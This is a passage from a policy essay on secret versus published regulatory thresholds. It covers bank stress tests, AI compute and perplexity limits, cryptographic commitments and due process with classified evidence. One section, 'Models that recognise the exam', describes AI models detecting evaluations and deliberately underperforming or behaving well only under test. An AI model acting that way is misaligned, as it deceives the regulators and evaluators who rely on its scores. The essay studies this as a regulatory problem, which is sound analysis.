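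Nobody can tell yet which of them is right, because the first test to use models that went through public comment won't take place until 2027. It would support Barr's view if large banks moved into assets that the published formulas treat leniently and then suffered losses that the formulas missed. The Fed has kept one partial defence. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever hurts a given bank more, so a bank that arranges its trades to survive one may still suffer from the other.

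*Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) reports that the banking groups told an Ohio federal court on 3 December 2026 that they were dropping their case. They had got most of what they wanted, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the hidden equations were lawful. For other regulators, the episode is better evidence about how long secrecy lasts than about whether it works. The Fed had stronger reasons for secrecy than most regulators, including economists' proofs that hiding a test can improve banks' behaviour, but it still gave way to companies that could afford to sue.

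### Counting the operations in AI training

Several legislators chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as the measure for singling out the most powerful AI models. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, unlike a model's score on an exam.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many people use it.

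California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. A company that has trained, or started to train, a model above this threshold is a "frontier developer". It must publish a report when it releases such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, though they may redact some details. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois, based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act stops a developer from releasing a model merely because it crosses the threshold, so developers gain much less by staying below it than they would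 under a licensing rule.

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore triggers full duties for its developer in the EU but none by itself in California. Legislators probably expected fewer models to be in this position. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

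On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quoted Kaplan as adding that many of the models used "considerably less", and reported a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning. A reader replied that the wording does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more. If one of them did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and has the duties the law places on the company as a whole. But the law requires a report only for each new frontier model, so Anthropic would not have to produce one for the Claude models below the threshold.

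### Gaming compared with going out of date

Anthropic's models, like the Spanish firms, fall below a published threshold, but probably for a different reason. The Spanish firms clustered just under €6 million to avoid what happened above it. A developer that wanted to avoid SB 53 would likewise stop just short of 10^26 operations, since every operation it gives up reduces performance. Models that used far less don't fit that pattern. Anthropic's simpler explanation, which Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports, is that better algorithms and more reinforcement learning now produce more ability per operation.

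The threshold went out of date because the link between compute and ability changed while the number stayed the same. The figure of 10^26 goes back at least to a presidential order of October 2023. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations at first would need about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. An equally capable model would then fall below the threshold without anyone trying to evade it.

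A threshold can also become outdated by covering too many firms. Spain's €6,010,121.04 sales threshold doesn't rise with inflation, so a firm will eventually cross it even if its real sales never grow.

Observers can look for gaming by checking whether cases pile up just below the line and whether those cases differ from their neighbours on another measure. They can detect an outdated threshold by checking whether cases far below the line now have the quality the rule was written to catch. Better tests and audits help against gaming, while fixing an outdated threshold requires someone with the power to change it. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold. SB 53 has a state department recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but leaves the decision to the legislature.

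Keeping an outdated threshold secret does not fix it and probably makes it worse. Within a day of Kaplan's disclosure, backslashN argued that it undermined international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon need less compute than the agreements would cover. Outsiders could make that argument about California's 10^26 threshold because the number was public. If California had classified it, Anthropic could have published the same figures, but the public would have had nothing to compare them with.

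### Perplexity as a yardstick

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a measure that follows a model's ability more closely than compute does. Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which would be about 0.69 for this model. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

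On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that models acquired transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once their loss fell below 0.8. He expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI systems do.

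This would be a public threshold, but only OpenAI can currently run the test, because it measures models on private code. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their figures hard to compare. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), three forecasters at the AI Futures Project, reply in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset.

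Kaplan objects that the measure is easy to game. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises the argument, a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, and so escape the limit at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model built never to produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single such token in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, which is the worst possible score.

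An inspector would notice a missing letter, but subtler forms of gaming are likely. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out anything the company had suppressed. Even then, they expect disputes about what counts as gaming. For example, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, which would affect its perplexity but might also be good engineering.

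Hiding the limit would help very little here, because the company would again lose very little by masking, however much it masked. A secret test text would help somewhat more, because the company would have to spoil its predictions on text in general instead of only on the test passages, but the missing Z would defeat that precaution too.

Kaplan has another objection that doesn't involve cheating. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. This can make the model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal index of overall ability.

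| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the strongest of the four. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not capture such gains. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misbehaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Companies that shifted their effort this way would comply with the limit but could still make the public less safe.

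Neither critic rejects the measure outright. Kaplan would track it alongside tests of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues would support even the bare proposal if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because they think people would probably notice flagrant gaming and could then improve the standard.

### Models that recognise the exam

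Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect when a car was being tested in a laboratory. But an AI model may learn to tell a test from ordinary use without anyone intending it, and may then behave differently. Pachocki expects models to become more aware that they are being evaluated as their loss falls.

This already makes scores harder to interpret. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated measure of misbehaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, one of its smaller models, to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. The larger model may behave better, but Kaplan cautions that growing awareness of evaluation complicates the comparison, since a model could get the same lower score by behaving better only when it detects a test.

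Suppose a model could answer 80 of the regulator's 100 questions about attacking networks, but detects that it is being tested and answers only 20. It avoids the licence requirement whether the threshold T is 55 or 65, and whether or not its developer knows the number. The developer may have concealed nothing and may sincerely believe the score, and in that case hiding the threshold deters nobody. The regulator would do better to copy the emissions inspectors by disguising its questions as ordinary work and checking what the model does after release.

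## Deciding what to publish, what to withhold and for how long

After the Volkswagen scandal, American inspectors kept the emissions limit public but stopped announcing how they would test cars. A regulator of AI models could also publish its limit and withhold its test methods, or it could divide the rule into public and secret parts in several other ways. The best division depends on what the regulator would lose by publishing each part.

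Manes points out that almost any published rule helps somebody evade it. A criminal could study a police department's use-of-force policy to learn how to escape without having force used on him, yet nearly every American department publishes its policy. Manes would accept the fear of evasion as a reason for secrecy only if the government activity is especially easy to evade, knowing the rule would really help people evade it, and the evasion would undermine the government's ability to do its job, not just make the job a little harder.

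Publishing a rule does less harm than publishing the argument behind it. Woods observes that people who disagree about why a rule is good can often still agree to adopt it, and that disclosing their reasons may drive some of them away. A town council might put up a stop sign because some members want safer streets and others want drivers to notice the shops. The council could lose its majority for the sign by publishing those motives, but not by publishing the duty to stop. Similarly, officials may need privacy while they argue about whether the threshold T should be 65 or 75, but that doesn't justify withholding the 70 they settle on.

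### A public threshold and secret questions

In the exam for AI models, the simplest option is to announce that T is 70 and keep the questions secret. Developers can then plan, voters can debate the number, and rivals know that they are held to the same threshold. The main drawback is that a developer able to mask a model's skill knows how much of it to hide.

If the regulator puts its secret questions to a model running on the developer's computers, the developer can read them in its records afterwards. The regulator can run the exam on its own machines instead, but then it needs a copy of the model, which the developer will worry could be stolen.

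A regulator can reduce the damage from leaks by giving each model a different test. Suppose it writes 500 questions and draws 100 at random for each test. A developer that obtains 50 of the questions will find about 10 of them in any test. If its model can answer 75 per cent of the questions, training it to fail the leaked ones lowers its expected score from 75 to 67.5, which is enough to avoid needing a licence. The regulator therefore also has to keep replacing questions.

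Drawing each paper's questions at random also introduces luck. A model that can answer 65 per cent of the 500 questions will score 70 or more on about one paper in seven. Drawing 400 questions would remove nearly all the luck, but it would expose most of the collection at every sitting.

A dishonest official could keep drawing papers until one gave the score he wanted. Nobody could prove it later, since any paper might have come up by chance. To prevent this, the regulator can finalize the question-drawing program in advance and start it from a number that no official controls, such as the result of next Saturday's lottery.

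### A public screen before a secret assessment

A regulator can also publish a rough measure that determines which developers have to take the exam, and keep secret the threshold T that applies to them. Developers below the published measure can then ignore the scheme.

American export controls on advanced chips are a precedent for publishing a threshold while withholding some of the evidence used in individual decisions. In October 2022 the Commerce Department published a rule requiring a licence to export a chip to China if it reached 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. A manufacturer of ordinary laptop chips could check the figures and see that the rule did not affect it. Officials decide licence applications case by case and may rely on intelligence about a buyer that the exporter never sees.

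Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that calculated as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It complied with the published rule, although the department had hoped to keep chips of about that power out of China. In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange condition, so the A800 needed a licence too. The published threshold had let Nvidia design a chip to fall just below it, and officials took about a year to respond. But everyone could see what had gone wrong, and manufacturers knew the new limits as soon as the department published them.

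A screen for AI models could use training compute, although that measure tends to go out of date. The regulator can set the threshold low, because a harmless model above it only has to be tested. But developers whose models are above the threshold still don't know whether a score of 68 will be enough for a licence.

### A range, a safe harbour or an answer

The regulator can help those developers by announcing that T lies between 65 and 75. A developer whose model scores 50 or 90 then knows the result, and if scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, only about a tenth of models would be in doubt. Voters could also debate the range, for example by objecting that even 75 is too low. But very cautious developers will treat 65 as the threshold, even for harmless models.

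A safe harbour is a promise that officials won't act against anyone who meets a public condition, even if they break the secret rule. For example, the regulator could exempt every model that scores below 60. Officials could not then use T to penalise a developer whose model scored below 60, which answers the main objection to applying Dan-Cohen's argument to secret thresholds. The regulator could also use conditions other than scores, such as exempting models that developers supply only to hospitals, or models below a certain size.

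The safe harbour may also protect dangerous models. The regulator can withdraw protection from a developer that deliberately hid a model's skill, but it should not do so merely because a model later proves more capable than expected. If the regulator lowers the limit from 60 to 50, it should also keep protecting models already on sale, or developers won't rely on the safe harbour.

A developer whose model scores 68 needs to be able to ask before release whether it requires a licence, and to rely on the answer, because neither a range nor a safe harbour helps in its case. The US Internal Revenue Service offers something similar. For a fee, taxpayers can describe a planned transaction and request a private letter ruling. They can generally rely on the ruling if their description was accurate, and the service publishes its rulings with identifying details removed.

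A binding answer protects a developer from being punished under a number it could not know, but it comes after the developer has paid to build the model. Repeated answers would also reveal T, so the regulator should answer only once for each model that a developer declares it intends to release. If the regulator has no deadline, the right to an answer becomes another way to delay a release, so the law might let a developer go ahead if it hears nothing within 30 days.

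### Publishing later

Laws often contain a sunset provision, which ends a measure on a set date. Woods proposes a "sunrise" provision for secret measures, which would make them public after a set time. Police cannot announce a sting operation beforehand, for example, but they can account for it afterwards. The delay has to be short enough that the people responsible can still answer for what they did. In 2013, the US Senate's tax writers promised to keep senators' suggestions secret for 50 years, by which time few of those senators would be alive.

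The regulator can release some parts of the exam sooner than others. It can publish questions as soon as it stops using them, which would help developers understand what the exam covers. An old threshold is harder to release safely. If T was 70 last year and usually moves by a point or two, publishing last year's number almost reveals this year's. The regulator then has to wait longer, change T by more than it otherwise would, or accept that developers will know roughly what it is.

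A promise to publish "when circumstances allow" does little to ensure publication. Manes explains that a decision to keep something secret becomes hard to reverse, because officials can picture the possible harm from disclosure much more vividly than its benefits, which are spread thinly across the public. President Obama said for years that he wanted a broader debate about surveillance, but the government began to release its legal opinions only after the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified documents in 2013. Lawsuits are slow too. Campaigners first sued for the legal basis of American drone killings in 2010, and the government took four years to release a single opinion. If a statute sets an end date for secrecy, officials must at least act to extend it.

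### Manes's five measures

Manes proposes five measures for judging a particular secret law. The first is its effect on people outside the government. Unlike secret rules for servicing military drones, which trouble hardly anyone, secret rules about whom a drone may kill trouble many people.

A secret law is foreseeable if someone who had read the public law could have guessed it. One American statute lets the FBI demand telephone billing records, and no reader would be surprised if a secret rule applied it to mobile phones. But few readers could have foreseen that a secret court would interpret a power to obtain things "relevant to an authorized investigation" as covering the phone records of every American.

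Manes also considers how much detail the government has disclosed. People learn almost nothing from a statement that surveillance will respect the Constitution, while the instructions given to agents in the field may reveal their methods. He thinks most disputes about secret law are about how far officials can go between these extremes. His remaining measures are the secrecy's duration and its depth, which is Pozen's measure of how many people know a secret and who they are. When President George W. Bush's administration first told Congress about its warrantless surveillance, it briefed only four members.

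In a sealed version of the exam rule, the published law lets the regulator stop "dangerous" models. A memo known only to the exam staff defines these as models that score 70 or more on an exam that gives half its marks for writing persuasive emails. The memo has no end date. In a bounded version, the published law requires a licence for any model that scores T or more on an exam about attacking networks, and states that T is between 65 and 75. A court and a legislative committee know the exact number. After a year, the regulator replaces the number and publishes the old one.

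The table gives each version a rough score from 0 (harmless) to 4 (the worst case), although Manes does not use numerical scores.

| Measure | Sealed version | Bounded version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on outsiders | 4: officials can stop a release | 3: officials can hold up a release until they grant a licence |
| Foreseeability | 4: nobody would expect "dangerous" to cover emails | 1: only the exact number could surprise anyone |
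| Detail disclosed | 4: one undefined word | 1: everything but the exact number and the questions |
| Duration | 4: indefinite | 2: a year, in which a developer may release several models |
| Depth | 4: only the exam staff know that the memo exists | 1: the public knows that T exists, and two outside bodies know its value |

The regulator greatly improved four of the scores without revealing T, which is how Manes hopes officials will use the measures. The effect on outsiders hardly changed, because the rule is meant to stop some releases. Adding up the scores would therefore be a mistake, since a rule that can ruin a company needs a strong justification even if its other scores are low.

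The scores also don't show whether 70 is a sensible number. Outsiders could not have scored the sealed version, because they would not have known the memo existed. Manes therefore wants the law to guarantee that the public always knows when a secret law exists, and to require a stronger justification for keeping a law secret than for classifying ordinary facts.

### Rudesill's rules for secret law

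Dakota Rudesill accepts that a government may need some secret law, but wants public rules to govern it. He set out his principles in *It's Time to Come to Terms With Secret Law*, published by Just Security.

His first principle is that public law must prevail over secret law. Secret law must stay within what the public understands the published law to mean, and it may limit the government's power but not enlarge it. He also rules out all secret criminal law, under what he calls an Anti-Kafka Principle, and adds that secret law may not impose other duties on the public.

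Read strictly, this would forbid a withheld threshold, because the secret number determines whether a developer needs a licence. A regulator could try to satisfy Rudesill by publishing a stricter rule than the one it applies. If the public law required a licence for every model that scored 60 or more, a secret policy of waiving the requirement below 70 would only relax it. But a government could abuse this method by publicly banning nearly everything and granting exemptions in secret, which would leave every developer dependent on officials' goodwill. The regulator should therefore publish only a rule that it would be willing to enforce as written.

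Rudesill also wants every secret law to be a shallow secret, one whose existence is public. Whenever the executive creates a secret law, it would publish a short "bell ringer" notice in the Federal Register. His sample notice lists the office that issued the law, the agencies concerned, the general subject (surveillance) and an index number, so that readers can count the secret laws. The law in the sample takes effect in March 2017, then expires and becomes public in March 2021.

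The four-year term matches a president's, so that each administration would have to review the secret laws it inherited and take responsibility for any it renewed. Four years would be far too long for an AI threshold, because the compute thresholds went out of date so quickly. One year would be better, although officials who must renew a rule every year may treat renewal as routine.

His last principle is that several people in each branch should review each secret law, and Congress should see all of them. He would also create a corps of non-partisan lawyers with clearance to read every secret law, so that nobody drafts a new one without knowing about the others.

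Congress has adopted only parts of this. A 2015 law requires the government to publish significant new opinions of the secret surveillance court, whether in full, in redacted form or in summary. In Just Security, after the 2024 election, Rudesill urged Congress to apply the same requirement to binding legal interpretations throughout the executive branch. A threshold that is a single number is awkward to redact, so the nearest equivalent is probably to publish a range, such as 65 to 75.

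### Tracing secret decisions back to public law

People can learn from Rudesill's notices that a secret law exists, but not whether anybody had the authority to make it. Kitrosser (2007), in *“Macro-Transparency” as Structural Directive*, argues that the US Constitution lets the president carry out laws in secret if people can trace his actions to a law that Congress passed in public. She calls this combination macro-transparency and micro-secrecy. She cites Alexander Hamilton's defence of the rule that Congress may fund an army for no more than two years at a time. The rule obliges legislators to debate the matter again and vote "in the face of their constituents".

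Under this approach, a legislature could openly authorise a regulator to license models that can attack networks, using a threshold that the regulator may keep secret for a year. Kitrosser also allows the executive to act first in a real emergency, but only until the legislature has time to act. A regulator that discovered a new kind of attack might therefore apply a secret threshold for a few weeks, but could not use the same emergency to justify keeping it secret for three years.

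It is difficult to decide how specific the public law has to be. Officials could use a statute telling them to "protect the nation from dangerous technology" to justify almost any secret threshold. Kitrosser acknowledges that broad statutes are common and that American courts rarely strike them down. In Senate testimony, Kitrosser (2008) noted that Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act partly to keep agencies from becoming "a parallel, secret law-making regime". It is also debatable whether choosing T is making policy, which she thinks should be done openly, or merely carrying it out. Moving T from 70 to 65 could keep dozens of harmless models off the market, even though it looks like a technical adjustment. A legislature can reduce the problem by publicly limiting the share of harmless models the regulator may restrict.

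Jonathan Hafetz, replying to Rudesill in Just Security, warned that publishing the law may not make it clearer. US officials had explained the legal basis for drone strikes in speeches since 2010. The policy for strikes away from active battlefields, for example, required "near certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured. But the government did not explain how it applied the standard to particular strikes, so the public could not tell whom it counted as a civilian.

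A regulator could exploit this by abolishing its secret threshold and publishing a rule against models that pose "serious cyber risks". It would no longer have secret law, but developers would know even less than before about which models were prohibited. Hafetz thinks such standards become clearer when courts or similar bodies apply them to particular cases, as American judges did when prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenged their detention. A regulator could partly clarify its own rule by publishing short accounts of its decisions with the sensitive details removed. For example, it might report that it cleared a model that could explain known attacks but could not carry one out.

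### Committing to a number in advance

Developers may also suspect that officials change the threshold to suit the case. Suppose T is secretly 75, and a company the minister dislikes submits a model that scores 72. Officials could lower T to 70 and claim it had been 70 all along.

A cryptographic commitment would expose this without revealing T beforehand. It works like a sealed envelope that everyone can hold a copy of. The regulator makes the commitment with a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find two texts that produce the same string. The regulator would use it as follows.

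1. In December, it writes "T is 75 for models submitted next year" and adds a long string of random characters.

2. It runs the whole text through the hash function and publishes the result, called a hash, in the official journal.

3. During the year, it decides cases using 75.

4. When the year ends, it publishes the original text, including the random characters. Anyone can put this text through the same function and check that the result matches the hash in the journal.

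If officials had switched to 70 during the year, they could not produce a text containing 70 that matched the published hash.

Without the random characters, a developer could find T by hashing the sentence with each of the 101 whole-number scores from 0 to 100 and seeing which result matched. If the random string is 128 bits long, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible strings for each value of T, and a computer testing a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all for one value.

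The regulator could still cheat by publishing two commitments, one to 70 and one to 75, and later opening whichever was convenient. The law should therefore allow only one commitment for each period, and provide that decisions lapse if the regulator refuses to open it. Officials could also keep T the same but make the questions easier, so that more models reached it. To prevent that, they would have to commit to the questions and the marking scheme as well.

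Even a perfect commitment proves only that the regulator did not change the threshold. A threshold of 5 would pass the check as easily as one of 75, although it would catch almost every model. Developers also cannot find out until the end of the year whether officials applied the threshold they committed to.

A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could shorten the wait. The regulator could use one to show a developer that its model's score was at or above the committed T, without disclosing T. Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, designed a record-keeping system in which officials can prove that secret records follow a secret rule, and cannot back-date them. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a similar system for court-ordered surveillance, which ran efficiently at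 the scale of the US federal courts. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to their secret actions and prove that their behaviour is consistent. These proofs depend on the records being right. If T is 75 and an examiner adds up the marks wrongly, recording 76 instead of 66, the proof will show that the model reached the threshold.

### Signs that a design is failing

A regulator can ask each developer to predict the result when it submits a model. If nearly every prediction is right, developers have probably worked out the threshold, and the secrecy now burdens only newcomers. If companies that employ former officials predict 19 results out of 20 correctly, while other companies predict only 11 correctly, the threshold has probably leaked to the well connected, and the regulator should publish it for everyone. If even careful developers are often wrong by a wide margin, the published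 description of the exam is misleading.

Developers might also cancel harmless models that would have scored 50, or release them only abroad, because they cannot tell how much margin is safe. These losses won't appear in the regulator's record of decisions, so the regulator has to ask companies what they have abandoned.

It is also a bad sign when officials talk freely about what they claim must stay secret. Manes recalls that American officials discussed drone killings with reporters, on and off the record, while the government told courts that it could not release the legal opinions behind them. He suspects the secrecy mainly helped the government resist further disclosure in court. A regulator that hints at T to journalists but refuses to disclose it to developers invites the same suspicion.

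An expiry date on secrecy can fail without anyone noticing. If officials renew the secrecy every year with the same paragraph of reasons, they have probably stopped reviewing it. The outside bodies that know the threshold may stop checking too. Woods warns that checks by a trusted third party can create trust that the third party has not earned. If a committee has known the threshold for three years and never questioned a decision, the regulator may be excellent, or the committee may not be reading the files. The legislature can find out which by having someone with a clearance rework a random sample of the decisions from the original papers.

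## Telling a party the case against it when the evidence is classified

William Greene was general manager of an American engineering company that did secret work for the armed forces. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his access to classified information, partly because confidential informants had linked him to Communists, and he lost his job. Officials had questioned him at hearings, but he never learned who the informants were, and his lawyer could not question them. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled in his favour, saying that when a government action seriously injures someone and depends on findings of fact, officials must show that person the evidence so that they can try to disprove it.

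The Court held only that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised officials to take away a man's livelihood while withholding the evidence against him. It did not decide whether the Constitution ever allows this. American judges still start from Greene's case, but Judge Fisher (2019), in *Kashem v. Barr*, a case about the No-Fly List, treated it as setting a general rule of disclosure, which national security can limit. An agency with classified evidence therefore has to work out how much it must still disclose.

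### What the party stands to lose

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. If an agency's action takes none of these, the affected party has no constitutional right to see the evidence, even if it loses a lot of business as a result.

In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected a due process claim by the drone manufacturer DJI. The Defense Department had repeatedly put DJI on a public list of "Chinese military companies" without advance notice. Listed companies cannot contract with the department, and DJI said two large customers had stopped buying from it. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote that an official stigma takes away a company's liberty only if it formally excludes the company from government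 contracts or largely shuts it out of its trade. DJI's appeal relied only on the second ground, but DJI was still the market leader. In an earlier case, the court had protected a dairy company that sold almost everything to the government and could not have survived an official finding that it lacked integrity.

Companies can more easily show that they have lost property. In 2012 President Obama ordered the Chinese-owned Ralls Corporation to give up four wind farm projects it had bought in Oregon. According to *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls had a vested property interest, which the president could not take away without due process.

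Under the exam for AI models, a developer ordered to withdraw a model already on sale could make a similar argument. A developer waiting for its first licence would have a weaker claim, because American courts generally protect a benefit only if the law entitles the recipient to it.

### Weighing the value of disclosure

If the party does have something to lose, judges decide how much procedure it is owed using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case about a man who had lost his disability benefits when officials stopped them. They consider how much the party would lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how far a better one would reduce that risk, and the burden the better procedure would place on the government and the public.

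Suppose wrongly blocking a model costs its developer $50 million, and the examiners have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If showing the developer its marked paper would reduce that chance to 4 per cent, disclosure would save the developer an expected $3 million (6 per cent of $50 million). If replacing the exposed questions would cost $1 million, the regulator should show the paper.

Judges do not make this calculation, and classified evidence would make it very hard to do. Only the government knows what harm disclosure would cause, and it may describe that harm as a dead informant or a missed attack. Judges usually give the harm great weight. In *Kashem*, the court accepted that the government's interests in fighting terrorism and protecting secrets were "of the highest order". The party's best argument is often about the risk of error, because it can point to a specific mistake that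 disclosure would have let it correct.

### Notice and the unclassified evidence

The D.C. Circuit applied this test in 2001 to the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that the State Department had designated as part of a foreign terrorist organisation. The designation made it a crime to give the group material support and let the government freeze its money in American banks. The court held that the department should normally have told the group that it was considering a designation, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before deciding, but that the department could withhold the classified evidence.

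Ralls had received more of a hearing than the Iranian group. It had met officials from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, and had given them evidence, but nobody had told it what the officials were worried about. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2014) reported that the court found this process insufficient because Ralls could not tailor its evidence to the committee's concerns or "rebut the factual premises" of the president's decision. A company that doesn't know whether officials are worried about its owners, its equipment or the location of its turbines may send them evidence that doesn't address their concerns.

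The court required the government to give Ralls notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond, but it did not guarantee that Ralls could keep the wind farms. Mondaq later reported that the government had produced unclassified documents.

Agencies sometimes want to summarise unclassified evidence instead of disclosing the documents. In the No-Fly List litigation, a trial judge allowed this because classified and unclassified sentences can be mixed in the same report. On appeal, Judge Fisher recognised the difficulty but said that the government must generally disclose the unclassified evidence itself.

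The party's right to see the evidence then depends on what officials classify. If they classify a whole file when only two pages are sensitive, the party loses its right to see the other pages unless a judge examines the file and objects.

### A summary or a cleared lawyer

The Ninth Circuit has required the government to do more than disclose its unclassified evidence. In 2004 the Treasury froze the assets of Al Haramain, a Muslim charity in Oregon, and then designated it as a supporter of terrorism, telling it only some of the reasons. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), the court wrote that "the opportunity to guess" at the government's reasons is no substitute for notice. The court allowed the Treasury to use classified evidence but required it to reduce the unfairness where it reasonably could.

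The Treasury could have told the charity the case against it by providing an unclassified summary, or by letting the charity's lawyer obtain a security clearance and read the documents under a protective order, which restricts what a lawyer may do with them. A cleared lawyer might notice that a report confuses two organisations, but may not be able to ask her client about it without disclosing what she has read. She remains the client's own lawyer, unlike the special advocates that some other countries use.

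The charity still lost its challenge to the designation. The court concluded that better procedure would not have changed the result, and so treated the Treasury's errors as harmless.

### What travellers on the No-Fly List were told

In 2010, ten people sued after officials stopped them from boarding flights. At the time, a traveller could complain to the Department of Homeland Security, which would eventually reply that it had completed a review, without confirming or denying that he was on the No-Fly List. The only way to find out whether the complaint had worked was to buy another ticket and try to board.

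In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon held that this procedure violated due process and the Administrative Procedure Act. The government changed it the following year. It told several of the plaintiffs that they were not on the list and reconsidered the others' cases. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that represented them, noted that the new promise to tell people their status covered US citizens and lawful permanent residents.

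| What the traveller could learn | Before 2015 | From 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether he was on the list | Nothing | Yes, in a first letter |
| Which criterion he met | Nothing | Yes, in a second letter if he asked |
| Why officials thought so | Nothing | Sometimes, in an unclassified summary |
| What evidence they had | Nothing | Only what the summary contained |
| The final result | A letter saying that the review was complete | A signed order, with reasons where security allowed |

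Four American citizens who remained on the list argued in *Kashem* that the new procedure was still unfair. Three had received fairly detailed summaries, one of which alleged that the man had told the FBI about joining and training with an armed group in Somalia. The fourth man learned only that the government had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of a trip to Yemen in 2010.

The four also objected to the standard of proof. Officials could list a person on "reasonable suspicion" that he posed a threat, even if they thought he probably did not. Judge Fisher acknowledged that courts had accepted this standard only for temporary restrictions such as a brief police stop, whereas the flying ban was indefinite. He upheld it anyway, because Congress had told officials to stop people who "may" be a threat. Such a low standard makes secret evidence harder to answer, since a traveller has to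 dispel a suspicion without knowing what caused it.

The court did set a stricter rule for withholding reasons. The government may keep a reason from a traveller only if the reason is classified and "truly implicates national security", and if a summary, disclosure to a cleared lawyer or some other compromise would unduly endanger security. Otherwise it must give a full statement of reasons.

All four men still lost. The court accepted that the government could not summarise the undisclosed reasons, and nothing in the record showed that the men's lawyers had clearances. It added that the men had not shown how disclosure would have helped them, because the government had generally told them its reasons and those reasons were enough. This argument is fairly persuasive for the three men with detailed letters but much less so for the man who knew only about Yemen, because he could not show that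 a missing reason would have mattered without knowing what it was.

The men also complained that the government had not disclosed the list's four criteria until well after they sued. The court relied on the case of John Gilmore, who had refused to show identification at an airport, and replied that the men were entitled to fair notice of the policy but not of its written text. Even without seeing the text, anyone could expect a list of suspected terrorists to include people who train with terrorists.

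The ACLU (2019) said the ruling let the government hide behind exaggerated claims of secrecy. The government had never charged any of the four with a crime, and had barred each from flying for more than nine years.

### A judge reading alone

An agency that withholds evidence from a party can usually still show it to the judge. Lawyers call this ex parte, in camera review. "Ex parte" means only one side takes part, and "in camera" means the judge reads the papers in private. The other side usually knows that the government has filed something but not what it contains.

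Under *Kashem*, the government has to tell the judge what it has withheld, why, and why a less drastic step would not have worked. A witness with personal knowledge must describe the material in enough detail for the judge to test these claims, and the judge's review should be "thorough and critical".

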